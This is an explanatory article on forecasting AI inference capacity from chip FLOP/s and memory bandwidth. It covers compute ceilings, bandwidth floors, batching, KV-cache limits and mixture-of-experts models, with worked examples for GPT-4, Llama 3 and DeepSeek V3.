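# Forecasting AI inference capacity from chip speed and memory bandwidth

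## What an inference forecast counts, and the terms it uses

Inference is the running of a trained AI model, which happens every time a person asks a chatbot a question or a program sends the model a task. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, so tokens per second is the usual measure of how much inference a set of chips can do. A forecast of inference capacity estimates how many tokens per second a cluster of chips in some future year can serve when running a given model.

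Forecasts of AI labour depend on this number. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI (2025), argues that if labour limits economic growth and AI can fully substitute for workers, the workforce can grow as fast as the stock of AI chips, which companies can double in a year. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong essay, estimates how many copies of a human-level system its developer could run at once by dividing the available computing power by what one copy needs. Thousands or tens of thousands of human researchers drive AI progress today, so a population of copies in that range or above could speed up AI research, while a very small one would change little.

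Revenue forecasts also depend on capacity. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". OpenAI went from 0.2 gigawatts of computing and $2 billion of annualised revenue in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025. Friar says that revenue also pays for chips, so the correlation alone does not show which causes the other. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and needs annual revenue on the same scale to recoup it. Whether it can earn that much depends partly on how many tokens the chips can produce for sale.

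### How a model answers a request

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. While the model is in service, these are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip, and the chip has to move them to its arithmetic units each time it uses them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move this way per second. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations on fractional numbers (FLOPs) the chip performs per second, written FLOP/s. A model too big for one chip runs on several, and the forecaster adds up their speed and bandwidth.

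A forward pass is one run of data through the model. Answering a request takes two phases, which Ma and Patterson (2026) describe as very different in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token per pass, rereading the weights each time. The decode passes have to run one after another because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass.

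Decode also rereads a record of the conversation so far, called the KV cache. To choose the next token, the model's attention mechanism compares the current position with all the earlier ones. Repeating the work on earlier tokens at every step would be very wasteful, so serving software stores two sets of numbers for each token in each layer, a key and a value, and reuses them. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the cache's size for LLaMA 2-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. The weights take 26 gigabytes and the cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four such conversations take more memory than the weights. Newer designs compress the cache heavily. For Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts it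 at about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens.

### Operations and bytes

Most calculations in the field use two quantities. The first is the number of operations per token. Each parameter used for a token contributes one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all used for every token, therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

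The rule leaves out attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. The omission matters little for short prompts. In a worked example with a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1,024-token prompt, *How fast can an LLM go?* finds that attention adds about 2%. The error becomes significant for prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, and Epoch AI's model of serving counts attention separately.

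The other quantity is the size of the weights in bytes, which depends on precision, the number of bits that store each parameter. Lower precision rounds the numbers more coarsely, but inference usually tolerates this better than training does. For the invented model, on an invented chip with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and enough memory to hold it, the figures are:

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | Time to read them once |
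|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 200 GB | 50 ms |
| 8 bits | 1 | 100 GB | 25 ms |
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 50 GB | 12.5 ms |

Every row has the same 200 billion operations, although many chips also perform operations faster at lower precision. Nvidia's chips perform twice as many per second at 8 bits as at 16.

Suppose the invented chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 8 bits. It then takes 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token and 25 milliseconds to read the weights. If it served one request at a time, it would use its arithmetic units less than 1% of the time. Converted into tokens per second, the 0.2 milliseconds gives the compute ceiling and the 25 milliseconds gives the bandwidth floor. In *How much AI inference can we do?*, Benjamin Todd (2024) treats these as upper and lower bounds on what a chip can serve in practice.

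### Batches and experts

Operators close most of that gap by batching, which means processing many requests in the same forward pass. The number of requests is the batch size. With a batch size of 100, the invented chip still reads the weights once, in 25 milliseconds, but it produces 100 tokens, and the arithmetic now takes 20 milliseconds. The chip can read and do arithmetic at the same time, so it comes close to using its full memory bandwidth and computing speed.

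Larger batches have two drawbacks. Each request has its own KV cache, so a larger batch produces more tokens but also requires reading more cache, and each user waits longer for each token. *All About Transformer Inference* gives an example with a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips, where each request has a context of 8,192 tokens. A step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds for a batch of four and about 21 milliseconds for a batch of 256. Total output rises from about 1,600 tokens per second to about 12,000, while the speed each user sees falls from 400 tokens per second to under 50. A capacity figure therefore means little without the speed per user.

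Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the weights used for one token, and the total parameters are all the weights stored. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and 671 billion in total. The 2-FLOP rule applies to the active count, so a token takes about 74 billion FLOP. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that the weights a chip must load grow almost in proportion to batch size, because different requests use different experts, until a large batch needs nearly all 671 billion. The batch shares this read among its tokens, but the read is about 18 times as large as for an ordinary model with the same arithmetic per token. A forecaster therefore can't estimate memory traffic from the active count alone.

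### Why prefill and decode meet different limits

The number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves determines whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits its speed. In prefill, a single read of the weights serves every token of the prompt. In a dense model (one without mixture-of-experts layers), arithmetic becomes the limit when a pass processes more than about 240 tokens on a TPU v5e at 16-bit precision, or about 295 on Nvidia's H100 at 8 bits. Most prompts exceed these thresholds on their own. In decode, each request contributes only one token per pass, so the operator needs hundreds of simultaneous requests to reach them.

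In the 70-billion-parameter example in *How fast can an LLM go?*, two H100s running at 8 bits and at their peak specifications would take 37 milliseconds to prefill a 1,024-token prompt, or 0.04 milliseconds per token. A decode step for 64 simultaneous requests would take 12.75 milliseconds, or 0.2 milliseconds per token, even though the requests share one read of the weights. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that for another model, Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

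These tendencies have exceptions that matter to a forecast. *SPAD* (2025), which models a chip like the H100, shows that prefill becomes more sensitive to bandwidth when prompts are very short, around 64 tokens, and that decode moves towards the arithmetic limit when batches are large. It also shows prefill moving towards the memory limit on very long prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the textbook's analysis, in which attention during prefill does more arithmetic per byte as the prompt lengthens. According to *FengHuang*, sparser mixture-of-experts models also push prefill towards the memory limit. Attention during decode, however, stays bandwidth-bound at any batch size because no two requests share a cache, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

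Some techniques can also generate more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size when bandwidth is the limit. Diffusion models generate all their tokens together and then refine them. Ma and Patterson expect these models to raise only the demand for arithmetic.

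Real systems fall short of their specifications. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s, or of peak bandwidth, that they achieve, so a percentage can refer to either peak. In its estimate of digital workers, Epoch AI assumed that inference uses 5% to 30% of peak FLOP/s. In its later work on the compute crunch, it fitted a model to benchmark runs and got 65% of peak FLOP/s and 30% of peak bandwidth. The estimates are compatible because the 65% applies only while arithmetic is the limit, and a chip that spends much of its time waiting for memory will average far less.

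### The units of capacity

Forecasts quote capacity in at least four units, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from mixing them.

Output tokens per second counts only the tokens a model generates. Tokens processed per second also counts input tokens, which take less chip time each and are usually far more numerous. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second and 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip H100 node. The gap can be much wider with long prompts and little tuning. A commenter on Todd's post who ran Llama 3 70B this way on eight H100s got about 100,000 input tokens per second and perhaps 3,200 output tokens per second.

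The total also depends on how cached tokens are counted. When a new request begins with text the system has already processed, the operator can reuse the stored KV cache and skip that part of prefill. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's own figures for 24 hours in February 2025: 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from cache, and 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek's volume for that day was thus 168 billion tokens counting only output, 434 billion counting output and uncached input, or 776 billion counting output and all input.

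Converting total tokens to output tokens requires an assumed ratio of input to output. Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms, a figure that very likely includes both input and output. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token and estimates about 130 million output tokens per second. At the 25-to-1 ratio Epoch AI uses for coding agents, the same total would include only about 46 million output tokens per second.

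Other forecasts count concurrent agents or copies, the instances of a model that can run at the same time, which requires assuming a speed for each one. *Counting AGIs* sets out a calculation by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson divided the computing rate of GPT-4's training run, 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, by 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token and got 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. In an interview, Davidson gave the speed as 10 words per second, which is about 13 tokens and would lower the count to 225,000. At 35 tokens per second, Epoch AI's rough minimum for a service that feels acceptable, the count would be about 86,000.

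Agent benchmarks fix the speed explicitly. In Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), capacity is the largest number of coding agents that a system sustains per megawatt while meeting targets for output speed and for the wait before the first token. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speed targets range from 20 to 180 tokens per second. The megawatts cover only the processors and their memory, not cooling or networking, so multiplying the result by a whole data centre's power rating would overstate its capacity. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now uses total throughput as the primary result instead, including input tokens served from cache. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens and outputs are often a few hundred, so nearly all of that throughput is input tokens.

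The full-time-worker equivalent is the loosest unit. It is the number of tokens per day divided by the number of tokens that one person's working day is worth. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 handled about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so GPT-5's daily tokens equal 80 million workers. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, a working day is worth 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the equivalent is 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

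Most of that spread comes from how a day's work is defined, and later authors have changed the definition further. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* originally assumed about 140 million tokens per eight-hour day and now assumes closer to 10 million, which is still about 40 times the figure based on thinking speed. The amount of work done per token also varies between models. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on an index of coding agents with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model.

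## The two bounds read off a specification sheet

Each of these units starts from tokens per second, and a forecaster can put upper and lower bounds on that number using two figures that chip makers publish. In the post *How much AI inference can we do?*, Todd divides peak FLOP/s by the FLOP per token to get the compute ceiling, and memory bandwidth by the bytes of weights to get the bandwidth floor. Todd often sees people stop after the first division, which gives an answer that is much too high.

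### GPT-4 on the A100

Todd's example is OpenAI's GPT-4 running on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020. OpenAI has not confirmed the model's size, but The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports leaked figures of about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which process each token. Those two experts and some 55 billion shared parameters make about 280 billion active parameters. A token therefore takes 560 billion FLOP, and at 16 bits the active weights occupy 560 gigabytes.

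The A100's specification sheet lists 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and a bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for one token takes 1.8 milliseconds, so the ceiling is about 560 tokens per second. Reading the weights takes 280 milliseconds, so the floor is about 3.6 tokens per second. No single A100 can hold the 560 gigabytes of weights, so both bounds are one chip's share of a cluster's output.

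To estimate where real output falls between 4 and 560 tokens per second per chip, Todd used a cost estimate from the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) puts the cost of serving GPT-4 on 128 A100s at $4.90 per million tokens. At a rental price of $1 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $128 an hour, so it must produce about 26 million tokens an hour. That is 57 tokens per second per chip. Todd rounds this to 60, which is about 10% of the ceiling and 15 times the floor.

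The figure of 57 tokens per second is inferred from the hourly price of an A100, so it changes with that price. At $2 an hour, the same estimate would imply 113 tokens per second. Patel and Wong also assumed large batches and high utilisation, and they warned that OpenAI's utilisation was sometimes very poor. They also wrote the cost in "cents" per thousand tokens, but must have meant dollars. Catching errors of this size is one of the better uses of the two bounds, since a cost in cents would imply about 5,700 tokens per second per chip, ten times the ceiling.

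Todd points out that 10% is well below the roughly 33% of peak that developers achieve in training, so a cluster computes more slowly in inference than in training. Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies started from the computing rate of GPT-4's training run. Patel and Wong's figures for that run, about 25,000 A100s at 32% to 36% of peak, give nearly the same rate, so Davidson's figure already reflects training losses. If inference reaches 10% of peak, the same chips would support roughly 90,000 copies rather than 300,000.

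### Why the width of the bracket does not depend on model size

Let *F* be peak FLOP/s, *M* memory bandwidth in bytes per second, *N* the number of parameters and *b* the bytes that store each one. For a dense model:

ceiling = *F* / (2 × *N*)

floor = *M* / (*b* × *N*)

ceiling / floor = (*b* × *F*) / (2 × *M*)

The ratio of the ceiling to the floor depends only on the chip and the precision, because the number of parameters cancels. A model ten times larger has a ceiling and a floor ten times lower. For the A100 at 16 bits, the ratio is 2 × 312 / (2 × 2), or 156.

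For the H100, Nvidia's next generation, *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) gives a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, or 590 operations for each byte the chip can read. Each one-byte parameter needs two operations, so the upper bound is 295 times the lower bound. The ratio is the same at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many operations per second and reads half as many parameters per second.

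This ratio is also the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, because the floor assumes one token per read of the weights. *How fast can an LLM go?* derives the same 295 from the dimensions of the matrices. The result is approximate because the dimensions cancel only if the inputs and outputs of each multiplication are ignored. These are small compared with the weights as long as the batch is small compared with the matrix.

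When storage and arithmetic use different precisions, *b* and *F* have to be set separately. Some operators compress only the weights to 4 bits and still do the arithmetic at 16 bits. On an H100, this quadruples the floor and leaves the ceiling unchanged, so the ratio of ceiling to floor falls from 295 to about 74.

Todd extended the GPT-4 example to newer chips. The table below gives the bounds for the same model at 16 bits, in tokens per second per chip. The output column uses Todd's inputs: 15% of the ceiling for the H100, a guess of 1.7 times the H100's output for the H200, and roughly four to seven times the H100's output for the B200, based on a SemiAnalysis comparison.

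| Chip | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling | Floor | Ceiling / floor | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 557 | 3.6 | 156 | 57 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 1,770 | 6.0 | 295 | 265 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 1,770 | 8.6 | 206 | 450 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 4,020 | 14 | 281 | 1,060–1,850 |

Todd concludes that inference throughput rose about 20-fold in five years while FLOP/s rose about eightfold, and attributes the difference partly to added memory bandwidth. Bandwidth can't explain the whole difference, because it rose only fourfold from the A100 to the B200. Larger batches probably account for some of the rest, as Todd suggests, and some may come from differences between the estimates being compared. Todd notes that the SemiAnalysis figures for the two newer generations used prompts of 32,000 tokens, while the GPT-4 estimate used 8,000.

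The H200 has a narrower bracket than the H100 because it has faster memory and the same arithmetic speed. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* argues that we should expect wide brackets in general because a flat chip's arithmetic capacity grows with its area, while its connections grow only with the length of its edge.

### Mixture-of-experts models

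Todd treated GPT-4 as a dense model of 280 billion parameters and said so in a footnote. That treatment is right for a single token, because the chip reads only the experts that token uses. But for a large batch, the chip reads nearly all 1.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 3,600 gigabytes, which takes 1.8 seconds to read at an A100's bandwidth.

If the floor counts all the weights, it falls to 0.56 tokens per second. The ceiling stays at 557 because the arithmetic still depends on the active parameters. The gap between the two bounds therefore grows by the ratio of total to active parameters. That ratio is 6.4 for GPT-4, which makes the ceiling about 1,000 times the floor on the A100. For DeepSeek V3 the ratio is 18, and the ceiling is about 5,300 times the floor on the H100.

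In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research group, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) assume that the chips read all of a model's weights for every token, even when serving one user. They model DeepSeek V3 on eight chips with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth each and get 52 tokens per second, which corresponds to reading roughly all 671 billion parameters for every token. If the chips read only the 37 billion active parameters, bandwidth would allow about 860 tokens per second.

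The lower bound is too low for a system that generates one token at a time, because it doesn't need most of the experts. The ratio between the two bounds is more useful as an estimate of the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit. For DeepSeek V3, that is roughly 5,300 tokens per pass, rather than 295. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI regularly ran GPT-4 at batch sizes above 4,000. Because each token used two of the 16 experts, each expert processed only about 500 tokens per pass.

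### Conditions for the ceiling

Most factors the ceiling leaves out reduce real output, so omitting them doesn't invalidate it as an upper bound. Attention adds arithmetic, chips wait for memory and for each other, and no application sustains the speed on the specification sheet. A forecaster can still set the ceiling too low in a few ways.

One mistake is to use the speed for the wrong precision. An H100 running at 8 bits can exceed a ceiling calculated from its 16-bit speed by up to a factor of two. Sparsity, meaning weights set to zero, can cause a similar error. Nvidia's chips can skip part of the work when two of every four weights are zero, and its specification sheets often quote a doubled speed that assumes this. For an ordinary model, the doubled speed gives a ceiling twice as high as it should be. If the developer has pruned the model this way, the undoubled speed gives a ceiling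 that is too low.

The parameter count also has to match the model that answers. Using GPT-4's total parameters instead of its active ones would lower the ceiling from 557 tokens per second to 87, which a well-run system could beat. The ceiling covers only tokens that the chip processes. Input tokens served from a stored KV cache skip most of the arithmetic, so a count that includes them can exceed the ceiling without any chip exceeding its peak speed.

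### When output falls below the floor

The floor is less secure, and its name can mislead. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* uses the same calculation, bandwidth divided by weight bytes, as an upper bound. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on H100s, it gives 24 tokens per second. This is the fastest a single user could receive text per chip's worth of bandwidth, and more FLOP/s would not raise it. Todd uses the same number as the least the chip should produce in total, on the grounds that operators will serve many users at once.

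For a single request that gets one token per pass, real output is somewhat below the floor. In *MLSYSIM* (2026), a software model of machine-learning systems, output closely follows bandwidth. In a simulation of Llama 3 8B on one chip, 10% more bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, close to the 9.1% expected if memory reads took all the time. Raising peak FLOP/s by 10% had no effect.

Measured systems fall further short. In *Llama 3.3 70B very slow*, a user on the forum of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, complained of getting about 40 tokens per second from two H200s. If the weights were stored at 16 bits, memory bandwidth limits that pair of chips to about 69 tokens per second.

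Even a small batch more than makes up for this. In vLLM's *Performance Benchmark*, Llama 3 70B split across four H100s generated 128 tokens for each of eight simultaneous requests in 2.44 seconds. Each step took about 19 milliseconds. Reading the 16-bit weights at full bandwidth would take 10.4 milliseconds, so the system achieved only a little over half of its bandwidth. But each step produced a token for each of the eight requests, so total output was about 420 tokens per second, which is more than four times the floor for four H100s and 1.5% of their ceiling.

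*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports a measurement that doesn't fit this pattern. A model with 1.5 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, reached at most 200 samples per second, 63% of the floor, and batches larger than eight brought no improvement. The paper attributes this to the time spent reading weights, but a larger batch should spread that time over more samples. The paper also counts samples rather than tokens, so each sample may include the work of reading a prompt, which the floor leaves out.

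**Long contexts.** The floor counts only the weights, although every decode step also reads the KV cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators* calculates cache sizes at 16 bits for a context of 128,000 tokens, which is longer than some of these models accept:

| Model | Weights | KV cache for one request | Single-request output as a share of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 43 GB | 77% |
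| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 17 GB | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 350 GB | 618 GB | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 GB | 69 GB | 16% |

The last column divides the weights by the weights plus the cache. In a large batch, each token requires one read of its own cache plus a small share of the weights, so batching can bring total output back above the floor if one request's cache is smaller than the weights. Llama 3 70B meets this condition, but GPT-3 and Llama 2 7B would fall below the floor at any batch size.

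**Communication between chips.** Adding up the bandwidth of many chips assumes that they can all read memory at once, which they may not be able to do. According to a leaked description reported by The Decoder, GPT-4's serving cluster had 128 chips in a pipeline of 16 stages, with eight chips in each. A request passes through the stages in turn, so only eight chips work on it at any moment. Their combined 16 terabytes per second would yield about 29 tokens per second, while the floor for all 128 chips is 457. The cluster needs at least 16 requests in progress, one for each stage, to reach that floor.

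Splitting every layer across all the chips lets them work at the same time, but they must exchange results several times per layer. Davies and colleagues add the delay from these exchanges to each step of their model. They assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in small groups of chips and 1.5 microseconds in large ones. For one user of Llama 3 70B with a 4,000-token context, eight chips give 486 tokens per second and 128 chips give about 2,100. If speed rose in proportion to bandwidth, 128 chips would give about 7,800. Across the model's 80 layers, the exchanges between 128 chips take 0.36 milliseconds per token, more than twice as long as reading the weights.

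A chip produces no tokens while it has no requests, so forecasting tokens per year requires multiplying both bounds by the share of time the chips have work. Patel and Wong assumed that OpenAI moved its clusters to training experiments when demand was low, and said that their cost estimates would otherwise more than double.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can lift even a single request above the floor. Suppose a draft model proposes four tokens for GPT-4 on A100s, and GPT-4 checks all four in one pass and accepts three. The weights still take 280 milliseconds to read, but that read now yields three tokens. Ignoring the draft model's time, output is about 11 tokens per second per chip, compared with a floor of 3.6.

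The ceiling still holds because checking a token takes as much arithmetic as generating one. GPT-4 does the arithmetic for four tokens, which takes about 7 milliseconds, and delivers three. With a large enough batch, arithmetic would become the limit, and the rejected tokens would reduce the maximum from 557 tokens per second to about 420. Patel and Wong therefore describe the technique as useful only for small batches, where bandwidth is the bottleneck.

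### The debate in the comments

The most substantial criticism of Todd's post came from the commenter who had served Llama 3 70B on eight H100s. The commenter first objected that the post left out the bandwidth and memory that the KV cache needs. Todd asked whether the floor should then be even lower. The commenter thought not, because one request's cache would rarely exceed the weights in realistic use. The commenter's more basic objection was that the floor is equivalent to a batch size of one, which no large operator would choose, and so has little to do with what limits a real system.

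The commenter gave the example of Mamba, a type of model that keeps a compact summary of the text instead of a growing cache, so it can serve much larger batches. A Mamba model and an ordinary model with equally large weights have the same floor, although Mamba's real throughput would be much higher. Todd agreed that the floor was not tight and asked for a simple rule that would give a tighter floor.

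This criticism also rules out using the geometric mean of the two bounds as a central estimate, because batch size changes real output but neither bound. For the vLLM test with eight requests, the mean is about 1,650 tokens per second, four times the measured output. It matches better in two other cases, but only by luck. For GPT-4 on an A100 it is 45, close to the 57 implied by the cost figure, and for Llama 3 70B on eight H100s at 16 bits it is about 3,300, compared with the commenter's measurement of perhaps 3,200. Todd took his own central estimate from the SemiAnalysis cost figure and, as the commenter pointed out, did not use the floor.

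The commenter also argued that anyone who cares about errors of three to five times needs separate estimates for input and output tokens. They thought input tokens reach 50% to 75% of peak FLOP/s, far above the 15% Todd had suggested for GPT-4 on H100s. As a shortcut, they proposed halving the ceiling, which should give an estimate that is about right for input and three to five times too high for output. Todd agreed to add a note that input tokens can get much closer to the ceiling.

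The commenter's evidence was a measured rate of about 100,000 input tokens per second, described as close to full utilisation. The supporting calculation was 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per chip times eight chips, divided by 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token, which gives about 114,000 tokens per second. But 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> is the number of parameters, and each parameter takes two operations per token. The correct ceiling at 16 bits is therefore about 57,000 tokens per second, and the measured rate is 1.75 times that.

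Running the model at 8 bits would resolve the contradiction, because it doubles the chips' speed and brings the ceiling back to about 113,000 input tokens per second. The system would then have reached 88% of peak, which is very high for what the commenter called "basic out of the box stuff". Cached prompts are another possible explanation. At 65% of peak, within the commenter's own range of 50% to 75%, eight H100s would process about 73,000 input tokens per second at 8 bits, and the other 27,000 could have come from cache. The commenter didn't give the precision or say whether prompts repeated, so the figure is weak evidence of how close input processing gets to the ceiling.

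The output figure of 3,200 tokens per second is easier to believe. At 16 bits, it is about 17 times the floor for eight H100s and 6% of their ceiling. An estimate of half the ceiling would be nine times too high. That is more than the commenter's own margin of three to five times, though the commenter was using long prompts and little tuning.

Even if the input rate is too high by half, input and output tokens need separate rates. Todd's post suggests adding them together, so a request with 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens counts as 1,050 forward passes. This is a fair count of the arithmetic, but it doesn't predict time well. At the commenter's rates, the 1,000 input tokens occupy the eight chips for 10 milliseconds and the 50 output tokens for about 16. Applying the output rate to all 1,050 tokens would give 328 milliseconds, nearly 13 times the actual total.

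## Tighter bounds that account for batching, context and memory size

Todd's bounds leave out batch size. Adding batch size and the KV cache gives an equation that predicts output for any batch size and replaces the compute ceiling with a lower one for long texts.

### The batching equation

In one decode pass over a batch of *B* requests, the chip does the arithmetic for *B* tokens, reads the weights once and reads every request's KV cache. Let *A* be the FLOP per token, *W* the bytes of weights and *K* the bytes of KV cache per request. As before, *F* is peak FLOP/s and *M* is memory bandwidth.

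arithmetic time = *B* × *A* / *F*

data time = (*W* + *B* × *K*) / *M*

throughput = *B* / (the larger of the two times)

Using the larger time assumes that the chip reads and computes simultaneously. Epoch AI defends this assumption because one time usually far exceeds the other and because a chip can load the next layer's weights while it works on the current layer. Even with no overlap, a pass would take the sum of the two times, at most double the larger one. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses the same formula with the speeds a system achieves instead of peak speeds. So does Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study cards for a lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX.

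Take Llama 3 70B on two H100s, with weights, cache and arithmetic all at 8 bits and 8,000 tokens of context per request. The weights take 70 gigabytes and each cache takes 1.3 gigabytes. Leaving out the arithmetic of attention, the equation gives:

| Requests in the batch | Arithmetic time | Data time | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 ms | 10.6 ms | 94 | 94 |
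| 16 | 0.6 ms | 13.6 ms | 1,180 | 74 |
| 64 | 2.3 ms | 23.0 ms | 2,790 | 44 |

At a batch size of one, throughput is *M* / (*W* + *K*), which is the bandwidth floor with the cache included. For single-user decoding, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) divides the corresponding time per step, (*W* + *K*) / *M*, by the median time of 30 measured decode steps to get the share of the theoretical speed that a chip reaches.

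As the batch grows without limit, the weights' share of the reading time per token shrinks to nothing, but each token still requires one read of its own cache. Throughput therefore approaches whichever is lower:

upper bound = the smaller of *F* / *A* and *M* / *K*

The first term is the compute ceiling. The second, which Todd's post lacks, is the cache bound, which is memory bandwidth divided by the cache bytes of one request. For the two H100s, the compute ceiling is about 28,000 tokens per second and the cache bound is about 5,100, so the new upper bound is less than a fifth of the old one.

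The difference widens as context gets longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, each request has 36 gigabytes of cache, so batches of more than seven requests spend more time reading caches than weights. An H100 can read 36 gigabytes about 92 times a second, which limits it to about 92 tokens per second at any batch size, compared with a compute ceiling of about 4,000. At $2 per chip-hour, those reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens.

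Measurements support the cache bound. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) profiled GPUs and found that memory bandwidth was still the main limit on decoding with large batches. In every model it tested, the attention step spent more than half its cycles stalled, waiting for data. According to the paper, engineers had assumed without close testing that large batches make decoding compute-bound.

The design of the attention mechanism determines how much long contexts limit the rate of arithmetic. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and in grouped-query attention several heads share one set of keys and values. If *g* heads share a set and each stored number takes *p* bytes, Erdil shows that attention performs at most 2*g* / *p* operations per byte of cache. In Llama 3 405B, 16 heads share each set, which gives 32 operations per byte at 8 bits. *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025),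 earlier titled *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculates that this model's decoding approaches the same figure as its context grows. An H100 can perform 590 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its utilisation would fall towards 5%.

### The critical batch size

The batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, often called the critical batch size, follows from setting the two times equal:

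critical batch size = (*W* / *M*) / (*A* / *F* − *K* / *M*)

With no cache, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit is the ratio between Todd's bounds, which is 295 for a dense model on an H100. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, the cache raises it to about 960 requests with 1,000 tokens of context each. At around 1,450 tokens, reading one request's cache takes as long as the arithmetic for one token. From that length on, no batch is large enough to make arithmetic the limit.

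At short contexts, where the critical batch size exists, Erdil recommends raising the batch size no further than that. A larger batch slows every user without lowering the cost per token, so the operator does better to send extra requests to another set of chips.

In a mixture-of-experts model, *W* depends on the batch size. If each token picks its experts independently and uses one in every *s*, a batch of *B* tokens uses a share 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)<sup>*B*</sup> of the experts. DeepSeek V3 activates 8 of its 256 experts per token, so *s* is 32. One request uses 3% of the experts, 32 requests use about 64% and 100 requests use 96%. The floor based on total parameters is therefore the right one to use for batches of about 100 requests or more.

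Arithmetic becomes the limit only at much larger batches. Podcast Digest's *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served* summarises a rule from Pope's lecture that the best batch size is about 300 times the sparsity, or 2,000 to 3,000 tokens for a typical model. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) calculate 4,700 for DeepSeek R1 on H100s with 4-bit weights. R1 has the same architecture as V3. They multiply the dense figure of 148 by 32, but that ratio applies only to the expert layers. The whole model has only 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so its critical batch size is nearer 2,700, before counting the cache.

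### Memory capacity and speed per user

Chips must hold the caches of all the requests they are serving. If *S* is the total memory in bytes, the largest batch is (*S* − *W*) / *K*. At that size, the chips read their whole memory on every pass, which takes *S* / *M* seconds. When data movement is the limit, it follows that:

throughput with full memory = (*M* / *K*) × (1 − *W* / *S*)

The second factor is the share of memory left after storing the weights. At 8 bits, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 of the 160 gigabytes on two H100s, which leaves 56% for caches. That is enough for 68 requests of 8,000 tokens each, which limits throughput to about 2,900 tokens per second, compared with 5,100 for an unlimited batch.

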